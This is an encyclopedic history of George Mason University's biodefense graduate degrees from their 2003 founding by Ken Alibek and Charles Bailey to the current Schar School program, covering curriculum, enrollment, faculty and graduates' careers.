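# History of George Mason University's Biodefense Graduate Program

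## The founding of the degrees, 2001 to 2006

George Mason University, a public university in Northern Virginia, has offered graduate degrees in biodefense since the autumn of 2003. Biodefense means measures to prevent, detect, prepare for and respond to biological threats, especially deliberate ones such as an anthrax or smallpox attack. The related term biosecurity usually means keeping dangerous organisms, materials and knowledge from misuse, though some authors use it for protection against all biological threats. The Biodefense Graduate Program is now part of the Schar School of Policy and Government, but two scientists founded the degrees at a research center on the university's campus in Manassas, Virginia. One had helped run the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, and the other had spent his career on the US Army's defenses against such weapons.

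### The anthrax letters and the money

In September and October 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 more fell ill. Until then, biodefense in the United States had mostly meant protecting soldiers before exposure. The emphasis then shifted to treating civilians after an attack, and civilian laboratories took on more of the work. In *25 Years After 9/11*, Shaw (2026) wrote that September 11 and the anthrax attacks together reshaped the country's approach to biodefense and national security.

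The Washington Times (2003) reported in June 2003 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had raised its bioterrorism budget by 500 percent that year, to $1.3 billion. If that percentage is exact, the previous year's budget was a little over $200 million. Congress was also considering Project BioShield, a plan to speed up government purchases of drugs and vaccines against biological attack, at a cost of $5 billion to $5.6 billion over ten years. It became law in July 2004. Steve Fritz, president of the Maryland Technology Development Corporation, told the paper he could not say what work would have been done in other fields without the biodefense boom.

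### Two founders, a center and a company

Ken Alibek trained as a military doctor and rose to first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian branch of the Soviet biological weapons program. He defected to the United States in 1992, advised several government agencies, and in 1999 published *Biohazard*, a memoir about his work in the program.

Charles Bailey had spent 25 years in US Army research on infectious disease and biological warfare defense. He had worked at the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as a research scientist, deputy commander for research, deputy commander and finally commander. Between them, the two men knew how a state builds biological weapons and how a military laboratory prepares against them, though neither came from a policy school.

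George Mason announced its Center for Biodefense at a press conference in February 2002, with Alibek as executive director and Bailey as deputy director. In *Mason Responds to the Challenges of the Biosciences*, an article for the university's alumni magazine, Adolph linked the center to the events of the previous autumn. She wrote that Alibek was in the Hart Senate Office Building with other George Mason faculty, briefing members of Congress and their staffs on bioterrorism, on the day the anthrax letters reached Capitol Hill. The new center would do research and train doctors and scientists who specialized in infectious disease. By September 2003 it had become the National Center for Biodefense, with Alibek as executive director for education and Bailey as executive director for science.

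Sterling Phillips, chief executive of Hadron, Inc., stands beside them and the university's president, Alan Merten, in the photograph from the press conference. Hadron was a government contractor in Alexandria, Virginia, that did mainly intelligence and aerospace work. In 1999 it had set up a biodefense subsidiary, Advanced Biosystems. Alibek ran the subsidiary, and the U.S. Congress (2001) record of a House hearing on October 12, 2001, lists him as its president. Advanced Biosystems depended on federal research money. According to Hadron's *Form 10-K* (2002), an annual report to investors, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had awarded it almost $7 million to develop defenses that strengthen the body's general immunity, so that one treatment might work against many different agents. In 2001 the subsidiary brought in 22 percent of Hadron's $21.9 million in revenue.

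Hadron renamed itself Analex in July 2002. That December its subsidiary signed a memorandum of understanding with George Mason on joint projects and the use of the university's laboratories. Analex's *Form 10-K* (2003) values the DARPA contracts by then at almost $12 million and lists Alibek as chief scientist of the subsidiary, executive director of the center and a member of the George Mason faculty. Some of the company's other biodefense researchers also taught at George Mason and did research for the center, according to Analex's *Form 10-K* (2004).

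Alibek, who argued publicly that the country had too few biodefense experts, also worked for a firm that sold biodefense research and training, though none of this means the firm paid for the degrees. Analex did not profit from the biodefense boom for long. At the end of 2003, biodefense accounted for $0.6 million of its roughly $171 million in outstanding orders.

### What the university offered in 2003

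The center began planning the degrees in about the middle of 2002, a little over a year before the first classes, according to *Combating Biological Warfare in Fairfax County*, a local report published by Connection Newspapers in September 2003. Alibek and Bailey told the paper that the degrees would meet a need for professionals in a $6 billion biodefense industry. The university's publicity used the same figure without explaining what it counted. "We know there are no professionally trained biodefense experts in the country," Alibek said, which is hard to reconcile with Bailey's 25 years in the field. Alibek then conceded that such people existed, but said that many of them were "quite old." Bailey made a similar point about knowledge of offensive weapons, which he thought few Americans still had since the country gave up its own program "in the early 1980s." President Nixon had in fact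 ended that program in 1969, which if anything strengthens Bailey's argument.

New doctorates at Virginia's public universities need approval from the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia. Adolph reported the council's approval of a PhD in Biosciences at George Mason in the autumn of 2001. That degree was separate from the biodefense PhD, and its concentrations ranged from neuroscience to astrobiology but did not include biodefense. It remains uncertain when the council approved the biodefense PhD.

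The fullest contemporary description of the offer comes from the alumni magazine, where Snellings, in *University Launches Biodefense Graduate Programs*, set out a master's degree, a doctorate and two certificates. Students in the master's and doctoral programs chose one of four concentrations. Every concentration included the analysis of biological weapons threats, and each paired it with a different second subject:

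- medical defense
- engineering defenses and countermeasures
- nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop the spread of weapons
- counterterrorism and law enforcement

Connection Newspapers gave nearly the same list, but it named the third concentration as nonproliferation and "expert control," almost certainly a misprint for export control, the regulation of sales of sensitive goods abroad. The teaching material was to come from microbiology, medicine and aerobiology (the study of organisms carried in the air), as well as political science, history, law, forensics and engineering. Two laboratory scientists had designed the degrees, but half of the concentrations covered subjects that political scientists and lawyers usually teach, and the program later moved to the university's political scientists.

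The certificates were for working professionals who wanted graduate training without a full degree. The medical biodefense certificate assumed a background in science and covered the agents of biological warfare, epidemiology, immunology, toxicology and medical treatment. The certificate in biodefense strategic studies covered the history of biological weapons use, nonproliferation, the response to attacks, counterterrorism and civil rights.

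Shelton, Fleming and Meacham (2005), three George Mason librarians describing the Manassas campus library for a professional journal, gave the certificates different names, "Microbial Biodefense" and "Biological Threat and Defense." The university may have renamed them in the meantime. The librarians also left out the master's degree, which both 2003 accounts include, so their list is probably less reliable for the first year.

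Snellings described the intended students as people interested in the agricultural, medical, legislative or engineering side of the subject, along with employees of the biodefense industry and the federal government. Bailey considered the campus's closeness to Washington a selling point for these employees. Monique van Hoek, the graduate coordinator, ran the program day to day. She helped implement it, advised students, coordinated classes and was due to teach a course in the spring of 2004. She told Connection Newspapers that most of the students could not "believe their luck." Neither article lists the courses or the number of credits required.

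### How many students came

Sources differ on how many students first enrolled. Connection Newspapers reported in September 2003 that about 75 people from government and private industry had signed up for the first class. A year later, Anderson put the starting number at 90 in *Studying bioterrorism*, published in *The Scientist*. She counted only master's and doctoral students, so her figure should have been the smaller one. Late registration in autumn 2003 could account for the difference, though nobody at the time explained it. Anderson added that the program had grown to more than 200 students by then.

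In the autumn of 2005, Shelton and colleagues returned to 75 as the starting enrollment and gave 218 as the current figure. If Anderson's number for 2004 is right, nearly all the growth came in the first year and enrollment then leveled off, although the center had accepted about 48 more students for the spring of 2006. The faculty grew more slowly, from 12 to 19, so the number of students per teacher rose from about six to more than eleven.

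These numbers very likely all come from the university, and they do not separate full-time from part-time students. The distinction matters because the program recruited people with jobs, and 218 people taking a course or two each make a much smaller program than 218 full-time students. Still, the program grew enough that the campus library responded. The librarians had bought about 250 books on biodefense since 2003 and raised the program's journal subscriptions from nine to fourteen. By headcount, biodefense had also caught up with the university's bioinformatics program, which had 216 graduate students in 2005, up from 154 in 2001.

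### "First of their kind"

Snellings called George Mason's master's, doctorate and certificates in biodefense "the first of their kind in the nation and abroad." Shelton and fellow librarians wrote that the doctorate and certificates were the first in the world, but did not include the master's. A later recruiting notice, *Educating our next generation of leaders ... are you prepared?* (2008), instead called the program "unique" in its approach, which crossed academic disciplines, government agencies and national borders. All three statements come from George Mason or its employees, and neither Snellings nor the librarians explained what the "kind" was.

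The best independent support is Anderson's article, in which she described a new master's degree at Georgetown University, in Washington, as the second degree-granting program of its type in the Washington area, after George Mason's. The notice advertising it, *Master of Science program in biohazardous threat agents and emerging infectious diseases* (2004), gave a starting date of September 1, 2004, a year after George Mason's first classes. The department of microbiology and immunology at Georgetown's medical school sponsored the degree, which took one year and 30 credit hours. Courses included bioterrorism, biosurveillance (watching for signs of an outbreak) and the microbiology of threat agents. The notice addressed people planning careers in medicine, research or public policy, so the two universities sought many of the same students. Georgetown did not offer a doctorate in the subject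 alongside the master's.

Another nearby competitor, Johns Hopkins University, came later still. Its *Hopkins Biotech Program Enters Collaborative Relationship with USAMRIID* (2008) announced a master's in biotechnology with concentrations in biodefense, for part-time students who would work at USAMRIID, the Army institute that Bailey had once commanded. Johns Hopkins had already been in the field for years, but through a research center, the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies, which founded the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*.

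George Mason's claim to have been first in the Washington area therefore looks sound, and its claim to the first American doctorate in the field is plausible, since the known rivals offered only master's degrees. Nobody who used the word "abroad" offered any comparison with universities in other countries, so it is best read as advertising.

### The smallpox vaccine and HIV

The center was also in the news the month the degrees began. On September 11, 2003, George Mason announced laboratory evidence that smallpox vaccination might give some immunity to HIV. *George Mason University Scientists Suggest Link Between Smallpox Vaccination*, the university's text as carried by Infection Control Today, cautioned that the result might not hold in people, but Alibek called the outcomes "very encouraging." The experiment was based on a larger hypothesis that HIV had spread through Africa partly because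 countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox.

George Mason and two of its researchers had applied for patents before the announcement. Lenzer reported in *Smallpox study squabble* that scientists at George Washington University who had helped with the study were furious about the press releases and about a patent application that left out their university. Outside experts doubted the science. Wayne Koff of the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative told CBS News that the data were intriguing but reminded him of many preliminary results that had not worked out, and he was also skeptical of the African hypothesis. Donald Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, thought the idea made no biological sense. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* both rejected the work after peer review.

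It eventually appeared in a smaller journal as *Significantly reduced CCR5-tropic HIV-1 replication in vitro* (Weinstein, Weinstein and colleagues, 2010). Alibek and two of the George Washington scientists were among its authors. The researchers took blood from 20 naval personnel, half of whom had received the smallpox vaccine three to six months earlier. They excluded one vaccinated volunteer, who had a recurring skin infection from the vaccine virus, and infected cells from the other 19 with HIV. The virus can enter a cell through either of two surface proteins, CCR5 and CXCR4, and strains that use CCR5 cause almost all new infections. After 13 days, the CCR5 strains had multiplied four to five times less in cells from vaccinated people. Strains that use CXCR4 showed no significant difference.

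That laboratory effect is real, and *Long-term changes of serum chemokine levels in vaccinated military personnel* had reported something similar in 2006, though the protection disappeared when the researchers strongly activated the infected cells. But 19 blood samples cannot show that a vaccine protects anyone, and Weinstein and colleagues called for larger studies. A 2018 study of women, *Long-term effects of smallpox vaccination on expression of the HIV-1 co-receptor CCR5*, reported results that conflicted with the short-term laboratory findings. The historical hypothesis is weaker still, because the 2010 paper itself dates the start of HIV's rapid spread to the mid to late 1950s, some two decades before smallpox vaccination ended.

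Alibek's warnings about biological weapons also came under scrutiny. In July 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* published David Willman's investigation of him, "Selling the Threat of Bioterrorism." Alibek had probably left George Mason by then, though the exact date is uncertain. A U.S. Congress witness list from July 2005 still identifies him as executive director of the center. In 2006 he founded a pharmaceutical company, MaxWell Biocorporation, and the 2010 paper gives his address as another firm, AFG Biosolutions, in Maryland.

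## The move from a science center to a policy school, 2006 to 2016

George Mason moved the biodefense degrees out of the center at Manassas at about the same time as Alibek left. The center was still admitting students for spring 2006. *Educating our next generation of leaders* carried the university's recruiting notice on January 17, 2008, with a web address for applicants that belonged to the Department of Public and International Affairs, which taught political science and international relations. The transfer must have happened between those dates, though the exact date is uncertain.

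The university does not seem to have explained the move publicly. Alibek's departure may have left the degrees without a sponsor at the center. The center also had a large new laboratory to build, which may have contributed to the move. Both explanations fit the dates, but they are guesses, and the cause could have been something else, such as a budget decision.

The 2008 notice advertised "a foundation in the biological sciences with a focus on policy analysis," whereas the 2003 publicity had stressed science, technology and the fame of the center's scientists. It listed a master's degree and a doctorate but no certificates. The subject had also widened beyond biological weapons. By July 2010, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biodefense Graduate Program* (2010), students were learning to assess natural as well as man-made threats, and the program aimed to "bridge the gap between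 scientists and policy-makers."

### The courses of 2010-11

George Mason University's *Courses* (2010), part of the catalog for 2010-11, lists 33 biodefense courses. Twelve, such as theses, internships and seminars, have no fixed subject. Judging by their titles, twelve of the other 21 dealt with security, law or policy and six with science or medicine. The remaining three are hard to place: Biosurveillance; Agroterrorism and Food Security; and Into the Hot Zone, a course on working in high-threat environments.

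The table matches the 2003 concentrations with the courses that come closest to them, again by title.

| Concentration in 2003 | Closest courses in 2010-11 |
| --- | --- |
| Medical defense | Approaches to Bioweapon Medical Treatment and Response; Development of Vaccines and Therapeutics |
| Engineering defenses and countermeasures | Dispersal Patterns of Biological Agents; Biosurveillance |
| Nonproliferation | Nonproliferation and Arms Control; Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Policy and Security |
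| Counterterrorism and law enforcement | Examining Terrorist Groups; Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction; Legal Dimensions of Homeland Security |

All four subjects survived in some form, though engineering barely did. The course on dispersal patterns does not appear in *Courses* (2011), the following year's list. Students could also take courses on intelligence, ethics, international negotiation and the role of the military in homeland security, none of which fits neatly into the 2003 scheme. Some of these courses may already have been offered in 2003, since neither account from that year lists individual courses.

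The program's concentrations changed more than its courses did. By 2009-10 it offered only two, International Security and Homeland Security. Students could still take a course on vaccines but could no longer specialize in medical defense.

Students still needed two introductory science courses, one on bacteria and toxins and one on viruses, or the instructor's permission, before they could take the main policy courses. One of these was Biodefense Strategy and Policy, which George Mason University's *BIOD 609* (2009) describes as an evaluation of how well American, foreign and international policies strengthen defenses, improve intelligence and prevent proliferation. The same rule applied to Health and Security, which, according to *BIOD 620* (2009), covered the effect of AIDS on national and regional security, health in conflicts after the Cold War, and the security implications of advances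 in the life sciences. The law course also required the two science courses, although its subjects, according to *BIOD 723* (2009), included quarantine powers, privacy and the origins of the Department of Homeland Security.

The program required little or no laboratory work, as far as the catalogs show. The entries for Health and Security and the law course list zero laboratory hours. Even a science course, *BIOD 607* (2016), on toxins as weapons, had three hours of lectures a week and no laboratory. Only the strategy course's entry allows for laboratory time, up to six hours a week, which is probably left over from an earlier course or a default setting in the catalog.

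Students who wanted laboratory training could pursue a separate master's in biology at George Mason's College of Science, with a concentration in microbiology and infectious disease. *Biology, MS* (2011) advertised the degree to people seeking careers in biodefense, but the College of Humanities and Social Sciences offered the courses labeled "biodefense."

### What the degrees required

The doctorate took at least 72 credits, according to *Biodefense, PhD* (2009). *Biodefense, PhD* (2010) has the same structure for 2010-11:

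- seven required courses, worth 19 credits
- one advanced course in research methods, worth 3 credits
- four courses in the student's own concentration, worth 12 credits
- two courses from the other concentration, worth 6 credits
- a dissertation proposal and dissertation, worth 21 to 24 credits together

That left 8 to 11 credits for electives. A student with a master's degree or other graduate credit could ask the department to waive up to 30 credits, reducing the total to as few as 42.

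After their coursework, students took a qualifying exam. They then wrote a dissertation proposal and had to defend it in public before they could register for dissertation research. Once they had finished their research, they presented their results to their committee in a seminar and defended the dissertation before the university community. The department encouraged applications from scientists and from people trained in international affairs, political science, law, public policy or conflict resolution. All applicants had to submit a writing sample, such as a full-length research paper.

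The master's degree required 37 credits, according to *Biodefense, MS* (2009). Students took seven core courses worth 19 credits, then chose either a research project with 15 credits of electives or a thesis with 12 credits of electives. Both options required original work modeled on a conference paper or journal article. The concentration remained optional in *Biodefense, MS* (2010).

In 2011-12 the department cut the core of both degrees from seven courses (19 credits) to six (18 credits), as *Biodefense, PhD* (2011) and *Biodefense, MS* (2011) show. This suggests that it dropped a one-credit course, perhaps the Biodefense Colloquium, and kept the other six.

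### The laboratory at Manassas

The center continued its scientific work while the degrees moved toward policy. In 2005, the NIH had granted George Mason $25 million for a high-containment laboratory next to the Manassas campus, one of 13 such facilities it was funding nationwide. The Washington Examiner's *George Mason to study avian flu, anthrax in new lab* (2007) reported on September 27, 2007, that the university planned to break ground that day. Bailey still ran the center, by then renamed the National Center for Biodefense and Infectious Diseases.

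The building was to have Biosafety Level 3 laboratories, which have the containment needed for work with dangerous strains of diseases such as avian flu and SARS. Bailey said that researchers would develop vaccines and early diagnostic tests, and would also handle the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. He expected a temporary, prefabricated laboratory to arrive within seven to eight months. The builders would later incorporate it into the main facility, which he thought would take about two years. Asked about putting such a facility on a college campus, Bailey said the main danger was to the people working inside.

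Everything he described was research. George Mason was building a major biodefense laboratory at about the time it put political scientists in charge of its biodefense degrees, but there is no sign of a formal tie between the laboratory and the degrees. The Examiner's article does not mention the biodefense students, and the degree requirements in the later catalogs do not mention the laboratory. Individual students may well have worked there, particularly on dissertations.

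### New faculty

It is not clear who directed the program immediately after the move. Trevor Thrall, an associate professor of government and politics, was director by 2011 at the latest. The National Interest's undated profile *Trevor Thrall* calls him director and lists *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* as a forthcoming book, which the Libertarian Institute dates to 2011. His term had ended by July 29, 2015, when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *BioPrepWatch* (2015) described Gregory Koblentz, previously the deputy director, as "now the Director."

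Thrall taught international security, political communication and US military intervention. He had also coedited a book on threat inflation, the exaggeration of dangers to win public support, which examined how the Bush administration built support for the Iraq war. Alibek, by contrast, was known for warning that the biological threat was serious and neglected. The catalogs don't show whether Thrall brought his skepticism about threat claims into the biodefense courses.

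Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also came from the social sciences. She earned a doctorate in development economics and a graduate degree in strategy and defense policy, both in Paris, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It is uncertain when she arrived at George Mason. By 2025 she was the program's deputy director. George Mason University's *Schar School Professor Highlights Biological Weapons Treaty at National Academies Panel* (2025) reported that she spoke at an event for the 50th anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention, where she argued that future efforts should prioritize disrupting suspected weapons programs.

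### Early graduates

Most of the information about early graduates comes from the Pandora Report's *Program News*. Because the Pandora Report is the program's own newsletter, it features graduates who did well, and their careers may not be typical.

Daniel Gerstein, a West Point graduate with three master's degrees, received his doctorate in biodefense in 2009. He later served as deputy under secretary, and for a time acting under secretary, in the Department of Homeland Security's science and technology directorate. The school's alumni association gave him its Distinguished Alumnus award in 2015.

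David Bolduc, who finished in 2011, stayed closer to the laboratory. His doctoral work covered the mechanisms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, along with treaties and how to handle mass casualties. By 2016 he was a principal investigator at the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, and that year he won a science policy fellowship at the National Academies.

A doctorate in biodefense could lead far from biology. Brian Mazanec finished his in 2014 and the following year published *The Evolution of Cyber War*, a book about international norms for new kinds of weapons. He worked at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and taught in the program as an adjunct professor. He had become a director at the office by September 2021, when George Mason University reported that he had won a major award for federal employees.

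The master's graduates followed similar paths. Siddha Hover, who stayed on for the doctorate, worked as a contractor at the Department of Homeland Security. She was the department's only treaty analyst and checked that the research it sponsored complied with arms control agreements. Francisco Cruz, who finished in December 2015, was a biologist at the Environmental Protection Agency, where he advised on decontamination after biological incidents. Kathleen Danskin, whose employer did work for the federal health department, said she chose George Mason partly to gain work experience while she studied and to meet students who already had jobs in the field.

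Almost all of these people worked for the federal government or its contractors, as Alibek and Bailey had intended. Some of the students already had government jobs, so the degree was not necessarily what got them hired. Craig Wiener, for instance, was working at the Department of Energy while he studied for his doctorate.

### A merger and a new name

In August 2014 George Mason merged the Department of Public and International Affairs with its School of Public Policy to form the School of Policy, Government, and International Affairs (SPGIA). The School of Public Policy had begun as a research institute in 1990. In May 2016, after the businessman Dwight Schar gave $10 million, the university renamed SPGIA the Schar School of Policy and Government.

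No school was called the Schar School until more than twelve years after the biodefense program's first classes, and by then Alibek had been gone for most of a decade. Many accounts nevertheless say he founded the program "at the Schar School."

The merger and the renaming changed the doctorate very little. The table combines the requirements for 2009-10 and 2011-12 with those in *Biodefense, PhD* (2014), *Biodefense, PhD* (2015) and *Biodefense, PhD* (2016). The required-credits column includes the research methods course.

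| Catalog | Home of the degree | Required credits | Concentrations or fields | Minimum dissertation credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009-10 | Public and International Affairs | 22 | 2 | 21 |
| 2011-12 | Public and International Affairs | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| 2014-15 | Public and International Affairs | 21 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015-16 | SPGIA | 21 | 3 | 12 |
| 2016-17 | Schar School | 21 | 3 | 9 |

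The larger changes came between 2011-12 and 2014-15, when the degree was still listed under the old department. The department added a third field, Technology and Weapons of Mass Destruction, and widened Homeland Security into Terrorism and Homeland Security. It also lowered the minimum dissertation credits from 21 to 12 so that students could take more electives.

SPGIA's changes were mostly to admissions. From 2015-16, applicants for the doctorate needed a master's degree and a grade average of at least 3.00, and could start only in the fall. Earlier catalogs had sent applicants to the department's website for such details, so some of these requirements may not have been new. *Biodefense, MS* (2015) also lists an accelerated route to the master's for George Mason undergraduates. *Biodefense, MS* (2014) and *Biodefense, MS* (2016) describe the master's degree in the same words: "a foundation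 in microbiology and biotechnology combined with a broader security and organizational context."

George Mason University's *PhD in Biodefense Curriculum* lists seven core courses for 2016-17. Two were natural science courses that introduced bacteria, toxins and viruses. Another two covered biodefense strategy and global health security, and the other three covered international relations and research methods.

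The requirements barely changed with the renaming. The only clear difference in 2016-17 is that the minimum for dissertation research fell from 9 credits to 6. Adding the 3-credit minimum for the proposal brings the total to 9, but the heading above still gives 12. The same entry sends applicants to SPGIA's admissions website.

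## Degrees, courses, faculty and students at the Schar School, 2016 to 2026

The doctorate George Mason offers in 2026 is much like the one it offered when it named the Schar School ten years earlier. Students still need 72 credits and choose among the same three fields. The main change is an extra required course, Health Security Preparedness, which brings the core in George Mason University's current catalog to eight courses and 24 credits:

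- Emerging Infectious Diseases I: Bacteria and Toxins
- Emerging Infectious Diseases II: Viral Agents
- Biodefense Strategy
- Global Health Security Policy
- Health Security Preparedness
- The Scientific Method and Research Design
- International Relations
- an advanced research course, such as data analysis or program evaluation

A summary in George Mason University's *PhD Student/Faculty Handbook 2025-2026* (2026) lists seven core courses totaling 21 credits, but the detailed list on the next page has eight courses. The summary probably dates from before Health Security Preparedness became required. The catalog takes precedence under the handbook's rules.

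### From coursework to dissertation

Doctoral students take four courses in their chosen field, including two compulsory seminars, and two more courses from the other fields.

| Field | Compulsory seminars |
| --- | --- |
| International Security | Foundations of Security Studies; International Security |
| Terrorism and Homeland Security | Examining Terrorist Groups; Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction |
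| Technology and Weapons of Mass Destruction | Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Policy and Security; National Security Technology and Policy |

Even the technology field is mostly about policy. According to George Mason University's course descriptions, one of its seminars covers why states acquire such weapons and what happens when they do, and the other covers how governments make decisions about science.

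The core and field courses add up to 42 credits. The other 30 go to electives and the dissertation, so a student who takes the minimum 12 dissertation credits also takes six electives.

The qualifying exam consists of two eight-hour written papers, usually a week apart, one on the science and policy of biodefense and one on the student's field. Students work online and may use their books and notes. They may also use the internet if they cite what they find, but they may not work together. Anyone who fails a question can retake it once, and a second failure means dismissal from the program.

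Students who pass become candidates for the degree once they have defended a dissertation proposal and have an approved committee. From the proposal onward, they must register every fall and spring until the university library accepts the dissertation, even if they have all the credits they need.

### The master's degree, on campus and online

The master's degree requires 36 credits, or 12 courses. In the current catalog, its seven core courses are a Global Health Security Capstone and the first six courses on the doctoral list, which leaves out International Relations and the advanced research course. The capstone replaced an earlier choice between a research project and a thesis, and was already part of the degree in 2016-17. For the capstone in 2019, Annette Prieto collected tweets about vaccines and analyzed the replies to see whether hostile posts made people more afraid of vaccination.

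Students fill the remaining 15 credits with electives. The catalog's suggested electives cover health policy, international security, emergency planning and human smuggling, but not laboratory science. Undergraduates at George Mason with a grade average of at least 3.50 can start early and count up to 12 credits toward both degrees.

The online version of the master's had started by December 2018. Pandora Report's *Preventing Pandemics and Bioterrorism* (2018), the printed program for a talk by a federal health official that month, told readers they could complete the degree "anywhere in the world." Online students work through the material in their own time, without live classes, and can mix online and campus courses. They can now study only part-time, a restriction that George Mason University's web page for the degree did not mention in about 2023. The doctorate is still a campus degree.

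The master's, doctorate and certificate all appear in George Mason University's *DHS STEM Designated Degree Programs* (2025), a list of degrees that the Department of Homeland Security treats as science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The designation matters mainly to foreign students on F-1 visas, who can work in the United States for up to 36 months after finishing a designated program, according to George Mason University's *Costello College of Business expands STEM-designated graduate programs* (2025). The University of Northern Colorado's *STEM Designation* attributes 24 of those months to an extension for STEM graduates and excludes that university's online degrees. George Mason's online master's would be of little use to F-1 students anyway, because they must study full-time to keep their visas.

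A degree qualifies through its federal subject code, and the code for biodefense falls under microbiology and immunology. That category fits the program's origins better than its current courses, since only two of the master's core courses are in natural science. It is unclear when the designation began. The older web page does not mention it, but the university may not have advertised it yet.

### The certificate

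The graduate certificate in biodefense requires five courses, or 15 credits. Two are compulsory, "Bacteria and Toxins" and "Biodefense Strategy." Students choose the other three from a list that includes courses on viruses, biosurveillance, arms control, terrorism and medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and other treatments used after an attack or outbreak). Most students finish in a year to a year and a half, and they can study on campus, online or both.

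This certificate existed by 2014-15, when George Mason University's *Biodefense Graduate Certificate* (2014) listed it under the old Department of Public and International Affairs. It is probably new rather than a continuation of the two certificates from 2003, since the Virtual Biosecurity Center's 2010 listing mentions no certificate. The 2003 certificates also kept medicine and strategy apart, whereas this one requires a course from each side. The program also runs three related certificates, in terrorism and homeland security; global health and security; and science, technology and security.

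### A part-time student's route

Suppose someone with a government job in Washington starts the master's in the fall and takes two courses a semester. They would finish the twelve courses in three years without taking summer classes. The university advises students to take the core courses early but does not fix their order, so the sequence below is one plausible route.

In the first semester, the student takes Bacteria and Toxins and a research design course. The science course covers how dangerous bacteria cause disease, what they do to patients and how illness spreads through a population. For anthrax, that would explain why spores in an envelope can kill someone in a mail room. The research course comes from political science and teaches students to test an explanation with statistics or case studies.

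In the spring, students take two courses, Viral Agents and Biodefense Strategy. In the strategy course they evaluate policies, and by then they know enough biology to judge whether a proposed defense makes sense. In the second fall they take Health Security Preparedness and Global Health Security Policy, the latter of which covers natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and the international bodies that respond to them. They take five electives and the capstone over the last three semesters.

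The required science therefore ends after the first year. It teaches policy students enough to talk to scientists, but it would not prepare anyone to work in a laboratory. A microbiologist may already know some of the first-year material and would learn more from the policy courses. Both kinds of student enroll. Rebecca Earnhard, who finished the master's in 2017, came from homeland security and recalled many classmates from microbiology. She went on to research nuclear security at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

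The doctorate takes much longer. Without credit for earlier study, a student needs 17 to 20 courses before the qualifying exam, or nine to ten semesters at two courses each. The program director can accept up to 30 credits from a previous master's, which could reduce the coursework to ten courses over five semesters. Doctoral classes meet mostly from Monday to Thursday and start at 4:30 or 7:20 p.m., but part-time students will still need flexible employers, according to the handbook.

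Kimberly Ma, a doctoral student who had worked in public health, wrote a paper for the Biodefense Strategy course on how officials communicate the risk of bioterrorism. Ma turned the paper into a poster for a national preparedness conference in March 2024 and was considering the subject for a dissertation.

### Who teaches

The 2018 event program lists ten biodefense faculty, six of them adjuncts, who teach part-time and usually have another job. The table compares them with the faculty in the 2025-26 handbook.

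| | December 2018 | 2025-26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University professors | Gregory Koblentz, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Bonnie Stabile, Trevor Thrall | Koblentz, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Stabile |
| Adjuncts on both lists | Charles Blair, Robert House, Andrew Kilianski, Katalin Kiss, Phillip Thomas | The same five |
| Adjuncts on one list only | Jamechia Hoyle | Richard Cupitt, Daniel Gerstein, Ashley Grant, Forrest Hare, Saskia Popescu, Lauren Quattrochi |

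All of the growth is among practitioners. The handbook does not list Thrall, the former director, among the biodefense faculty, although the university's web page for the master's still names him. Stabile is also an associate dean and works on gender and public policy, so Koblentz and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are the only full-time professors who specialize in weapons and security.

None of the three is a laboratory scientist, so adjuncts teach much of the science. Kilianski, a microbiologist who has also worked for the Defense Department, teaches emerging infectious diseases and biosurveillance. House teaches the development of medical countermeasures and runs a firm that advises organizations seeking government support to make them. In 2003, by contrast, two laboratory scientists ran the degrees.

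Some of the practitioners teach policy, though. The program hired Ashley Grant in June 2019 to teach Global Health Security Policy. Grant has a doctorate in experimental pathology, studied viral hemorrhagic fevers in a maximum-containment laboratory, and later led audits of biosafety and biosecurity at the Government Accountability Office. When hired, Grant was working for the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government.

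The handbook may overstate how many adjuncts are still teaching. The university revised it in February 2026, but its biography of Gerstein still describes a book as due out in September 2022.

### Degrees awarded and jobs

Current enrollment is uncertain, but the number of degrees awarded gives some idea of the program's size. College Factual's *Microbiological Sciences & Immunology at George Mason University*, a profile on a website that compiles college statistics, shows 15 master's degrees and one doctorate in 2022. These were almost certainly biodefense degrees, because no other George Mason program on the STEM list has a code in the microbiological sciences and immunology group. The site's separate profiles, *George Mason University MS in Microbiological Sciences & Immunology* and *George Mason University PhD in Microbiological Sciences & Immunology*, show eight master's degrees and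 four doctorates, apparently for other years. Peterson's *Program in Biodefense*, an undated directory entry, lists 14 master's degrees and two doctorates.

If 15 students complete the master's degree each year and each takes three years, the program would have about 45 master's students at any time, plus those who drop out. Even with doctoral students, it probably now has far fewer than the 218 students it reported in 2005.

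The university's figures for where master's graduates of 2022-23 work are:

- federal government, 30 percent
- private companies other than consultancies, 30 percent
- state government, 20 percent
- consulting, 10 percent
- nonprofits, 10 percent

Every share is a multiple of ten, so the figures could be based on as few as ten people. They suggest a wider spread of employers than among the early graduates featured in the program's newsletter, but if the group was that small, one or two people could change that result. The accompanying list of top employers, which includes the FBI, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Deloitte, is identical to the one the university published for the graduates of 2017-21, so the university probably reused it.

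The university reported a median salary of $87,000 for that earlier group, while College Factual gives an average of $67,362 for the master's. The two sources may have counted different people, and many part-time students are already well into their careers when they graduate, so neither figure is a good measure of how much the degree raises pay.

Doctoral graduates have gone to the CDC, the National Institutes of Health and the State Department, among other agencies. George Mason University also lists Penn State and South Korea's Yonsei University among the graduates' recent employers.

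### Graduates and fellowships

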